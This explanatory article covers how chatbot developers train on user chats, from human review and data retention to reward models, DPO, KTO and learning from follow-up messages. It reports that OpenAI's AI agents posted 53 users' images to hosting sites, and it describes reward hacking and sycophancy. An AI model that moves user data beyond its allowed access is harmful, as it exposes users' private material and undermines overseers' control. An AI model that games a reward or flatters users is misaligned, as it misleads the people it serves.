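OpenAI's disclosure has been patchy. In June 2026, OpenAI did not mention human readers on the page explaining how it trains on conversations, and it promised only "steps to reduce" the personal information in training data. On another help page, OpenAI does disclose that staff and contractors may read chats, and says that it may send selected content to service providers for "data annotation". That term fairly describes Project Lily, but many users would not realise it means that a contractor might read their messages.

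The leaked guidelines and selection of prompts are good evidence of what reviewers were asked to do and what kind of text they saw. They cannot show how often the filter failed, what share of all chats reviewers read, or how much the reviewers' scores changed any model. They also do not show that OpenAI included people who had opted out, which would contradict its stated rule. Two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

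### Human review at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, the company said this applied to users who had the training setting switched on, and that it removed account identifiers first. Removing those identifiers does not by itself remove names from the messages.

Google is more direct with users, warning them in Gemini's privacy notice not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Some reviewers work for outside companies, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those companies. Reviewers judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who saw the daily sales query could therefore supply the monthly version, giving Google an answer for its model to imitate.

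Once a reviewer has seen a chat, Google can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. The same limit applies to related data, such as the user's language, device type and location. Google says these copies are no longer connected to the user's account, so deleting the account's activity does not delete them.

Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting stops Google from sending future chats to reviewers to improve its services, with some exceptions. People may still read chats for safety and security. Google can also use chats to create anonymised data for improving its services, whatever the setting. If a user with the setting off sends feedback, Google may collect that user's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files. Trained staff review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years. Google's feedback exception could therefore cover several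 conversations, whereas OpenAI's exception for rated chats covers one, however long.

### Stored data and the 53 images

OpenAI sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps training data. It promises to keep personal information in that data only as long as it reasonably needs to, including for research, and to review that need periodically. The longer it keeps the data, the more chances there are for some of it to leak.

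On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of training, and the links to the images were not publicly listed. By the time of the disclosure, OpenAI had got most of the images taken down and was still working on the rest. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, calls the incident the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

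OpenAI only partly explained how the agents came to have the images. It said the agents had sent out data from its internal training and testing systems, so the images were in those systems. The press reports include no explanation of why the agents had access to the images, or of whether the images belonged to their tasks.

OpenAI had already de-identified the data. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removes account details before training, then uses a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. The public version of the filter works only on text, so it would not remove a face, a street or a child's school uniform from a photograph. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people. Three people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that its anonymised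 data might still contain personal details.

The case shows that users' uploads can leave the company after de-identification, but not how often this happens. Fifty-three images are very few for a service as widely used as ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it cannot link the images back to the accounts they came from. That gives the images' owners some protection, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from notifying them of the leak.

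## Ratings and comparisons: how explicit feedback becomes a reward

Most chatbots collect explicit feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers side by side and ask which is better. To train on these clicks, developers usually convert them into scores, then train the chatbot to write answers that score well.

### What a click records

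When the shop owner clicks thumbs up under the monthly query, the log records only that the owner approved of the answer, not whether the reason was the monthly totals, the neat layout or the short explanation underneath. A thumbs down on the daily query would have been just as vague, because it wouldn't have identified the time period as the problem. People also have different standards, and some click thumbs up for any query that runs while others do so only for an exceptional one.

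People rate single answers by different standards. Asking someone to choose between two answers avoids this problem, because the same person judges both at once. The result is a preference pair, often stored with the time of the choice, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The record doesn't include why the person chose that answer or how close the choice was. If both answers make the same mistake, the person can only pick the tidier one.

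Paid reviewers who score several answers produce more pairs. The four answers that Project Lily's contractors scored for each prompt yield up to six.

### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose one answer over the other:

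P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the scores of answers A and B. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a probability, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

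Zeng and colleagues derive this formula from a simple model in which a person perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, and chooses the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance that the person chooses A is exactly the logistic function of the gap between the true scores.

This treats disagreement as error around one true ranking. But two shop owners may type the same vague request when one wants monthly totals and the other wants daily totals. The model then averages two real preferences as if one were a mistake.

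To build a reward model, a developer usually takes a language model and replaces the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single score. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In each pair, y_w is the winning answer, y_l is the losing answer, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the winner far above the loser, and large when it scores the loser higher.

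Suppose a developer revises the owner's request to "total sales per month". An early reward model scores the daily query at 1.0 and the monthly one at 0.2, perhaps because the daily query is longer. The gap of −0.8 means a predicted 31% chance that a reviewer prefers the monthly query. The reviewer picks the monthly query, so the loss is 1.17. Training moves both scores in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. With a step size of 0.5, the monthly score rises by about 0.34 and the daily score falls by the same amount.

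| | Monthly query's score | Daily query's score | Predicted chance that monthly wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.20 | 1.00 | 31% |
| After one judgement | 0.54 | 0.66 | 47% |
| After a second, identical judgement | 0.81 | 0.39 | 60% |

The second judgement moves the scores less because it is less surprising. In practice, training adjusts the reward model's parameters rather than two separate scores, so each judgement also affects the scores of similar queries. Among thousands of others, a single judgement would normally have a much smaller effect than in this example.

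A thumb or an emoji rates one answer without comparing it to a losing one, so developers can train a model to predict whether an answer will receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, using the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and labelled those without hearts 0. A 0 could therefore come from someone who disliked the answer or from someone who liked it but didn't add a heart.

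### How scores change the assistant

Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The symbol π stands for the chatbot in training, and π₀ for an unchanged copy of the model it started from. E(r(x, y)) is the average score of the chatbot's answers y to prompts x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has drifted from the starting model, and β sets how heavily the drift counts against it. To calculate the drift, take the gain of each answer,

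g(y) = log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. KL is the average gain over the chatbot's own answers. It is zero while the two models are identical.

The penalty is there because a reward model is only a rough guide to what people want. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model trained only to raise its reward may stop writing grammatically.

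Training can also go wrong less visibly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model built from users' chats favoured version 12 over its predecessor 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. But another reward model, built from internal chats, favoured version 12 only 43.7% of the time, and in a live test people used the characters slightly less. Training had fitted the model to quirks of the first reward model. The team now tries to keep such win rates below 65%.

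In theory, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1, so a smaller β shifts the chatbot further toward high-scoring answers. Suppose the starting chatbot gives the monthly query 40% of the time and the daily one 60%, and the reward model scores them 0.81 and 0.39, as in the last row of the table. The monthly query's share rises to 50% with β at 1 and to 98% with β at 0.1. A weak penalty can therefore lead the chatbot to give nearly everyone the same answer even when raters split 60–40.

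### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the trade-off formula in reverse. If scores determine the trained chatbot's probabilities, then its probabilities also reveal the scores it is implicitly using. The score gap between two answers must equal β times the difference between their gains. The rescaling step, which would require adding up every possible answer, affects both answers equally and cancels out. Putting this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

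L = −log σ(β · g(y_w) − β · g(y_l))

The symbols mean the same as before. At the start, both gains are zero, so the chatbot's implied chance that the monthly query wins is 50%. Suppose training raises that query's share from 40% to 70%, a gain of 0.56, and lowers the daily one's from 60% to 30%, a gain of −0.69. With β at 0.1, the implied chance rises to only 53%. It reaches 60% when the chatbot gives the monthly query about 98% of the time, the same result as reinforcement learning produced in the earlier example.

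DPO is simpler to run than reinforcement learning, but it learns from a fixed set of answers instead of scoring new ones throughout training. Nie and colleagues use DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, and rely on reinforcement learning for most of the improvement in engagement.

DPO still needs pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues developed, accepts single answers marked good or bad. Its name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The loss for one answer depends on the thumb:

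Thumbs up: L = λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (g(y) − z₀)))

Thumbs down: L = λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − g(y))))

Here z₀ is the reference point, the chatbot's average drift from the starting model. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count, and β controls how quickly the effect of a further gain levels off. The loss falls when an answer with a thumbs up gains more than the average drift, or when one with a thumbs down gains less. If the probability of the monthly query rises from 40% to 70% as before, its gain is 0.56 and the drift is 0.18. With β at 0.1 and λ_D at 1, the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, so training would keep raising the query's probability.

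The weights are useful because thumbs up and thumbs down can be very unequal in number. For example, business users who share feedback from the Playground see only a thumbs-down button, according to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good examples, in total, 1 to 1.5 times the weight of bad ones. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs down.

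In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, KTO outperformed DPO even with up to 90% of the good examples removed. In another test, KTO used only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model's, a difference within the margin of error.

These experiments used academic datasets, mostly comparisons that the researchers had split into single answers. They show that KTO can work without pairs, but they do not test how well it works with the way people click thumbs up or down in a real app. KTO largely ignores examples that conflict strongly with what the chatbot has already learned. This gives it some protection against wrong clicks, but it can also lead it to ignore correct feedback that is hard to learn from.

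### Who rates, and how that shifts the result

Few people rate a chatbot's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, found that users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, spread across 2% of conversations.

The design of feedback forms may discourage people from responding. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), a study at eBay, found that forms often gave users no clear reason to respond. "Your feedback will help improve the model" mainly describes a benefit to the company, and users can take a request for "helpful feedback" to mean that other feedback is unwelcome. Some people who care about privacy may also avoid the buttons because at OpenAI a rating can override an opt-out, so their preferences would be missing from the data.

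Even a low response rate can produce plenty of data, since 0.1% of a billion messages is a million reactions. The bigger problem is that people who rate responses may want different things from people who don't. Suppose 10,000 people ask for a database query, and the chatbot can give the query alone or with a long explanation. Beginners mostly want the explanation, and they rate more often.

| Group | Users | Share who rate | Ratings | Share who prefer the explanation |
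|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 80% |
| Experienced users | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 30% |
| Together | 10,000 | 1.4% | 140 | 40% of users, but 66% of raters |

Among all users, 4,000 prefer the explanation (1,600 beginners and 2,400 experienced users). Of the 140 users who leave ratings, 92 prefer it. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those ratings would score the explained answer 0.65 points above the other answer, whereas ratings from every user would have placed it 0.41 points below.

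Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the error. If the chatbot starts by giving each answer half the time and β is 0.5, it ends up giving the explanation 79% of the time. With representative ratings, the figure would have been 31%. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would not correct the error.

The developer could correct the result by giving each experienced rater ten times the weight of a beginner, which would bring the preference for the explanation back to 40%. This works only if the developer knows which group each rater belongs to and the people who don't rate resemble the raters in their group.

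Missing ratings make the correction harder. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the lack of a response does not necessarily mean dislike. Existing methods can correct for unrepresentative signals or for a lack of clear negative signals, but fail when both problems occur together. The paper covers implicit signals, such as a user copying an answer, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have both problems too.

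### What people reward

People rate an answer when they read it, often before they can know whether it was right. The shop owner might click thumbs up on a query that runs and looks plausible, then discover a week later that it counted refunds as sales. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common errors in preference data: people tend to favour longer answers and answers that are fluent but wrong.

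Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. They used an automated classifier to flag those in which the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, or make value judgements or personal decisions for them. Users rated the flagged conversations thumbs up more often than average.

Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But they remained above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. This makes sense, because users who don't realise they have been misled have no reason to click thumbs down. The study cannot show that the risky parts caused the approval, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated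 a different answer.

Han and colleagues found similar limits in the heart reactions that Meta collected. Users often gave hearts in emotional conversations or when saying goodbye. The reward model trained on them was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Such rewards can encourage sycophancy, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

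### Paid raters and AI graders

Paid raters solve some of these problems. The developer chooses them, gives them written rules, and can have them judge every answer in a sample. But they usually judge answers to someone else's requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats it as an open question whether paid raters' preferences carry over to ordinary users.

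Raters also disagree. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of answers in a set taken from users' chats. Training a reward model raised its accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three raters agreed, but its agreement with one randomly chosen rater barely changed, from about 59% to between 59% and 60%. Training on single, noisy judgements worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, because many of the random errors cancelled out.

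Rating errors that lean in one direction do not cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without having a real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Paying people to judge every answer ensures that each one gets a rating, but some of those ratings may mean very little.

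AI graders are cheaper and can judge far more answers, but they can miss what a user would notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without a user's complaint. They selected cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the fault, then asked a strong AI grader to choose between the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

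| Source of the faulty answers | Large model's revisions: grader chose the fixed answer | Small model's revisions: grader chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the researchers planted | 55% | 81% |
| Real conversations | 34% | 54% |

The figures for planted errors are more reliable. In both tests, another AI check decided whether a revision had fixed the fault, and it agreed closely with human checks on planted errors but only weakly on real conversations. Even so, 55% is a poor result when one answer is right and the other wrong. A further test suggested that graders have more trouble with faults they could not have fixed alone. An AI grader chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, and 72% when it needed the complaint. Developers therefore have a reason to keep users' judgements, which can reveal mistakes that the AI graders share with the chatbot.

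### Mixing the sources

Meta's experiments are the most detailed public evidence on combining user reactions with other judgements. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot with three reward models. Two were built from paid experts' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (0.3), and the third was for users' heart reactions. They varied the weight of the hearts and tested the results on live users.

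| Weight of hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. The researchers considered the smaller weight a good balance. Even at that weight, users gave more hearts to a chatbot that scored lower for helpfulness on the experts' reward model.

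Nie and colleagues later gave user reactions a smaller role. Their main reward came from trained raters' comparisons, because user reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. They tried to predict five signals: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation. They kept only the predictions of thumbs up and continued conversation, and used them to help select good answers for the model to imitate. They describe using such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question. Their model was for social chat, where success meant keeping people engaged, so user ratings could be more useful for tasks like database queries, where people can check whether the answer works.

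Sharma and colleagues tested whether a more carefully trained reward model shares the bias they found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. These prompts invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement or confirm a doubtful belief. Selecting answers this way barely changed the share of harmful ones. The reward model did not favour harmful answers as strongly as the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either.

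## Corrections and follow-up messages: learning from feedback users did not mean to give

Few people rate a chatbot's answers, but many react to them in their next message, as the shop owner did by typing "no, I meant per month". A developer who wants to train on such messages has to find them among ordinary requests, then decide what the model should learn from each one. Published experiments differ on how much training on them improves a model.

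### Kinds of implicit feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into five kinds. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations with more than one user message in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. After they set aside offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained. About a third of these (77) contained feedback, with 101 cases in total. The table shows how the cases divided among the five kinds, with examples adapted to the shop owner's chat.

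| Kind of feedback | What the shop owner might type | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Show my total sales for each month" | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Does that include refunds?" | 24 |
| Correction | "no, I meant per month" | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Thanks or praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Corrections are especially useful for training because they contain the fix. A user who rephrases a request ignores the first answer and gets a second one to nearly the same request. If the second is better, a developer can store the two as a preference pair. A request for clarification is milder criticism, since the answer may have been broadly right but incomplete. Users rarely thank a chatbot, probably because thanks, unlike a correction, don't get them a better answer.

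People do not always agree on what counts as feedback. When a second person labelled 68 of the same conversations, the two labellers' agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table does not include users who give up. A user who gets a wrong answer and closes the app leaves the same log as one who got what they wanted. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out users who ignore an error and move on, because that behaviour is informative only if someone already knows the answer was wrong. Only 334,319 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have a second message from the user, so the other two-thirds cannot contain feedback in a follow-up message.

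### Three public collections of chats

Providers keep their logs private, so the published experiments rely on chats that people agreed to make public. These collections differ in how people gave consent and what they used the chatbot for.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models that the researchers collected on a free website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side in the Chatbot Arena. They did not need an account and consented to the release of their chats by accepting the site's terms of use. About half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model that made many mistakes by today's standards. The researchers tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept unsafe ones so that others could study them.

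Many of these visitors were testing the models, so they may not have reacted the way someone with work to do would. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the chats as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

*WildChat* (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they actively agreed to let the researchers collect their transcripts. This produced a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. The requests are longer and closer to everyday use. Some users still typed identifying or sensitive details about themselves and other people.

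ShareLM gives contributors the most control. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a collection that combines existing datasets, including WildChat and chats from the Chatbot Arena, with conversations that people donate through a browser extension. At the time, it held more than 2.3 million conversations, nearly all from the existing datasets. Users accept the extension's terms once, and a banner then shows when it is recording and lets them pause it. Chats stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can delete them. After publication, users can still ask for a chat to be removed, but someone may already have downloaded a copy.

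All three collections consist of chats that people agreed to share. A provider that trains on chats by default would have far more conversations, from people who may never have thought about sharing them.

### Finding feedback automatically

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to search the million conversations for feedback. Their prompt described the five kinds of feedback and told the model to copy out each passage it found and label its kind. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages, in case the model had made it up.

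In conversations that a person had already labelled, Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback, of which 58 (43%) were correct. It found 58% of the real cases. It also identified the right kind of feedback in only 38 of the 134 passages. Some of the errors were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the human reader considered it a new question.

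The descriptions of the five kinds were essential. When the researchers asked Mixtral only to find signs of satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5, it returned 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels. It often picked out the user's opening request, which cannot be a reaction to anything. Asking for confidence ratings did not help either, because Mixtral gave the top score more than 96% of the time.

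Mixtral extracted 173,859 examples of feedback from the whole collection. If it was as precise as in the test, a person would agree with only about 75,000 of those extractions.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, gave GPT-4o-mini a new prompt with worked examples and a harder task: labelling every follow-up in a conversation. Its precision was 61%, but it found only 36% of the feedback. Newer models would very likely do better, though disagreement between human readers limits how well any detector can score.

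### How common the feedback is

Estimates depend heavily on the definition. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages in WildChat into five groups.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.1% | n/a |
| New request | 40.4% | 55% |
| New attempt with feedback | 26.5% | 36% |
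| Same request again, nothing added | 4.8% | 7% |
| Praise | 1.3% | 2% |

By comparison, users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated only 0.6% of turns. The new attempts in WildChat were also short, averaging 272 characters compared with 725 for opening requests, so most of their text was probably about what was missing or wrong. They made up 83% of messages after the fifth turn, since people who keep going that long are often still trying to get one thing right.

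Liu and colleagues found far more feedback. They read 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations in full and counted feedback in 30 of the second messages. The sample is small, and their definition was probably broader. For example, they treat "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but another reader might see it as the next step in the work.

Users may also give better chatbots more feedback. Earlier researchers had found only 11 pieces of feedback in 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot, even though the chatbot made 48 errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that people expect more from newer models and talk to them more naturally.

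### Treating follow-ups as thumbs

The simplest way to train on follow-ups is to treat praise as a thumbs up and complaints as a thumbs down. In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A person who didn't know which answers came from which model then compared 100 answers from each fine-tuned model with those of the same model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models won 69%, 81.5% and 77% of the comparisons.

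The models had only been pretrained, so training on almost any chats would have produced most of this improvement by making them behave more like assistants, whether or not users had praised the answers. To check this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen chats. With GPT-4 as the judge, that version beat the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on praised answers. Adding complaints through KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised the figure to 79%.

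Liu and colleagues tried KTO on a model that was already an assistant, Vicuna-7B, and found almost no benefit. They used GPT-4 to judge its answers on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written for the test, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed at 6.09 after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M and rose to 6.15 after training on WildChat. Its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral-7B, which started as a far weaker assistant, improved on both tests with either dataset, though in one case only slightly.

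A chatbot trained to treat all praise as a sign of success can also learn the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers earned praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. In examples they read, users praised a chatbot for answering something it should have refused. Some users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were encouraging the chatbot to go further as they tried to get around its safety training.

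Most complaints seem to have been about poor answers rather than refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in either collection and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere.

### Rewriting the answer the user rejected

If a developer treats the follow-up "no, I meant per month" as just a thumbs down, it loses the most useful part, the words "per month". The developer can keep that information by having a model rewrite the rejected answer using the user's correction, then training on the new version.

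In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and also measured how much a complaint helps a model rewrite the answer. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. The large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and the small one (Qwen3-8B) received complaints with different amounts of detail.

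| What the complaint revealed | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no complaint) | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The small model benefited more because it could fix fewer errors on its own. With 1,000 complaints from real chats, the large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. Those figures are less certain because success meant that the revision had dealt with the complaint. This measure favors revisions written with the complaint in view, even if they make the answer worse in other ways.

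Better rewritten answers do not guarantee a better model after training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests from WildChat and fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 of them at a time. GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint in one version and only the request in the others. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Answers used for training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
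|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions and the worst of the three on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because requests in WildBench usually spell out what the user wants, while a model trained on complaints learns to guess at wishes the user has not stated. In the same way, a model trained to answer "total sales" with monthly figures might give less weight to a request that clearly asks for something else.

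Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, got better results from a similar idea. They had Llama 3.1 8B revise its own answers using users' follow-up messages in WildChat, then paired each revision with the original and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. They also gave the model a short summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that person's other chats. As a control, they ran the same process with answers the model had rewritten without seeing the follow-up. All the figures below are win rates or scores from AI judges.

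| Test | Before training | Rewritten without the follow-up | Rewritten with the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| Held-out chats of WildChat users | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |

Compared with rewriting alone, the follow-ups raised scores by about one point or less on the general tests and by nearly six points on real users' chats, where the judge took each person's past preferences into account. In a small human study, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Llama 72.6% of the time, but the study did not separate the effect of the follow-ups from that of rewriting.

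The gains depended on strict filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without this step, the improvement shrank from around 20 points to about 3. Much of the improvement may therefore be due to the reward model used to filter the feedback.

They had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the chats with ones written by Llama, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. But the users' follow-ups were reactions to ChatGPT's original answers, so if Llama's replacement for the daily query had given monthly totals, "no, I meant per month" would have made no sense.

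The researchers had no suitable chats for reasoning problems, so they simulated the users instead. The simulated users pointed out which step of a maths solution was wrong, without giving the correct answer. Training on revisions of 10,000 faulty solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were unusually reliable because they pointed to errors that human experts had already marked.

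### Learning in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, introduced a method that needs no detector, reward model or rewritten answer. It relies on the fact that a model can usually tell what was wrong with an answer once it has the user's reply. The method, called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

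1. The software takes a request, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message.
2. It runs the model on the request alone and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the answer.
3. It adds the user's next message to the request, with a note that this message comes from the future and should guide the answer. It then records the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model does not write a new answer.
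4. It compares the two probabilities for each token.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that, given the request alone, tokens that became more likely in step 3 are more likely from now on, and those that became less likely are less so.
6. It repeats the process with the next exchange, using the updated model.

The comparison in step 4 gives each token a score, which researchers call its advantage:

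A_i = log(π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i))

Here x is the conversation up to and including the request, o is the user's next message, y_i is the answer's i-th token, and y_<i is the tokens before it. As before, π is the probability the model gives. The score is positive if the user's message makes the token more likely, negative if it makes it less likely, and zero if it makes no difference.

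Suppose the chatbot's first query selects the day, adds up the sales and groups the results by day. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the scores might look like this:

| Token in the daily query | Probability given the request alone | Probability with "no, I meant per month" added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "SELECT" | 98% | 98% | 0.00 |
| "day" | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| "SUM" | 90% | 92% | +0.02 |
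| "day", at the end | 95% | 85% | −0.11 |

The first "day", where the query went wrong, gets nearly all of the penalty. The second gets much less because a query that starts with days has to continue with them. A thumbs down would have penalized the whole answer, including the parts that were right.

The update then makes "day" less likely at that point. If the only alternative was "month", at 40%, and the step size is 0.1, one update lowers the probability of "day" from 60% to 54%. The correction is not part of the input in step 5, so the model becomes more likely to give monthly totals to anyone who asks for total sales.

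Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat with many complaints and requests for revision. For comparison, they also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from WildChat.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before training | After training on selected chats | After training on random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
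| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, difficult prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

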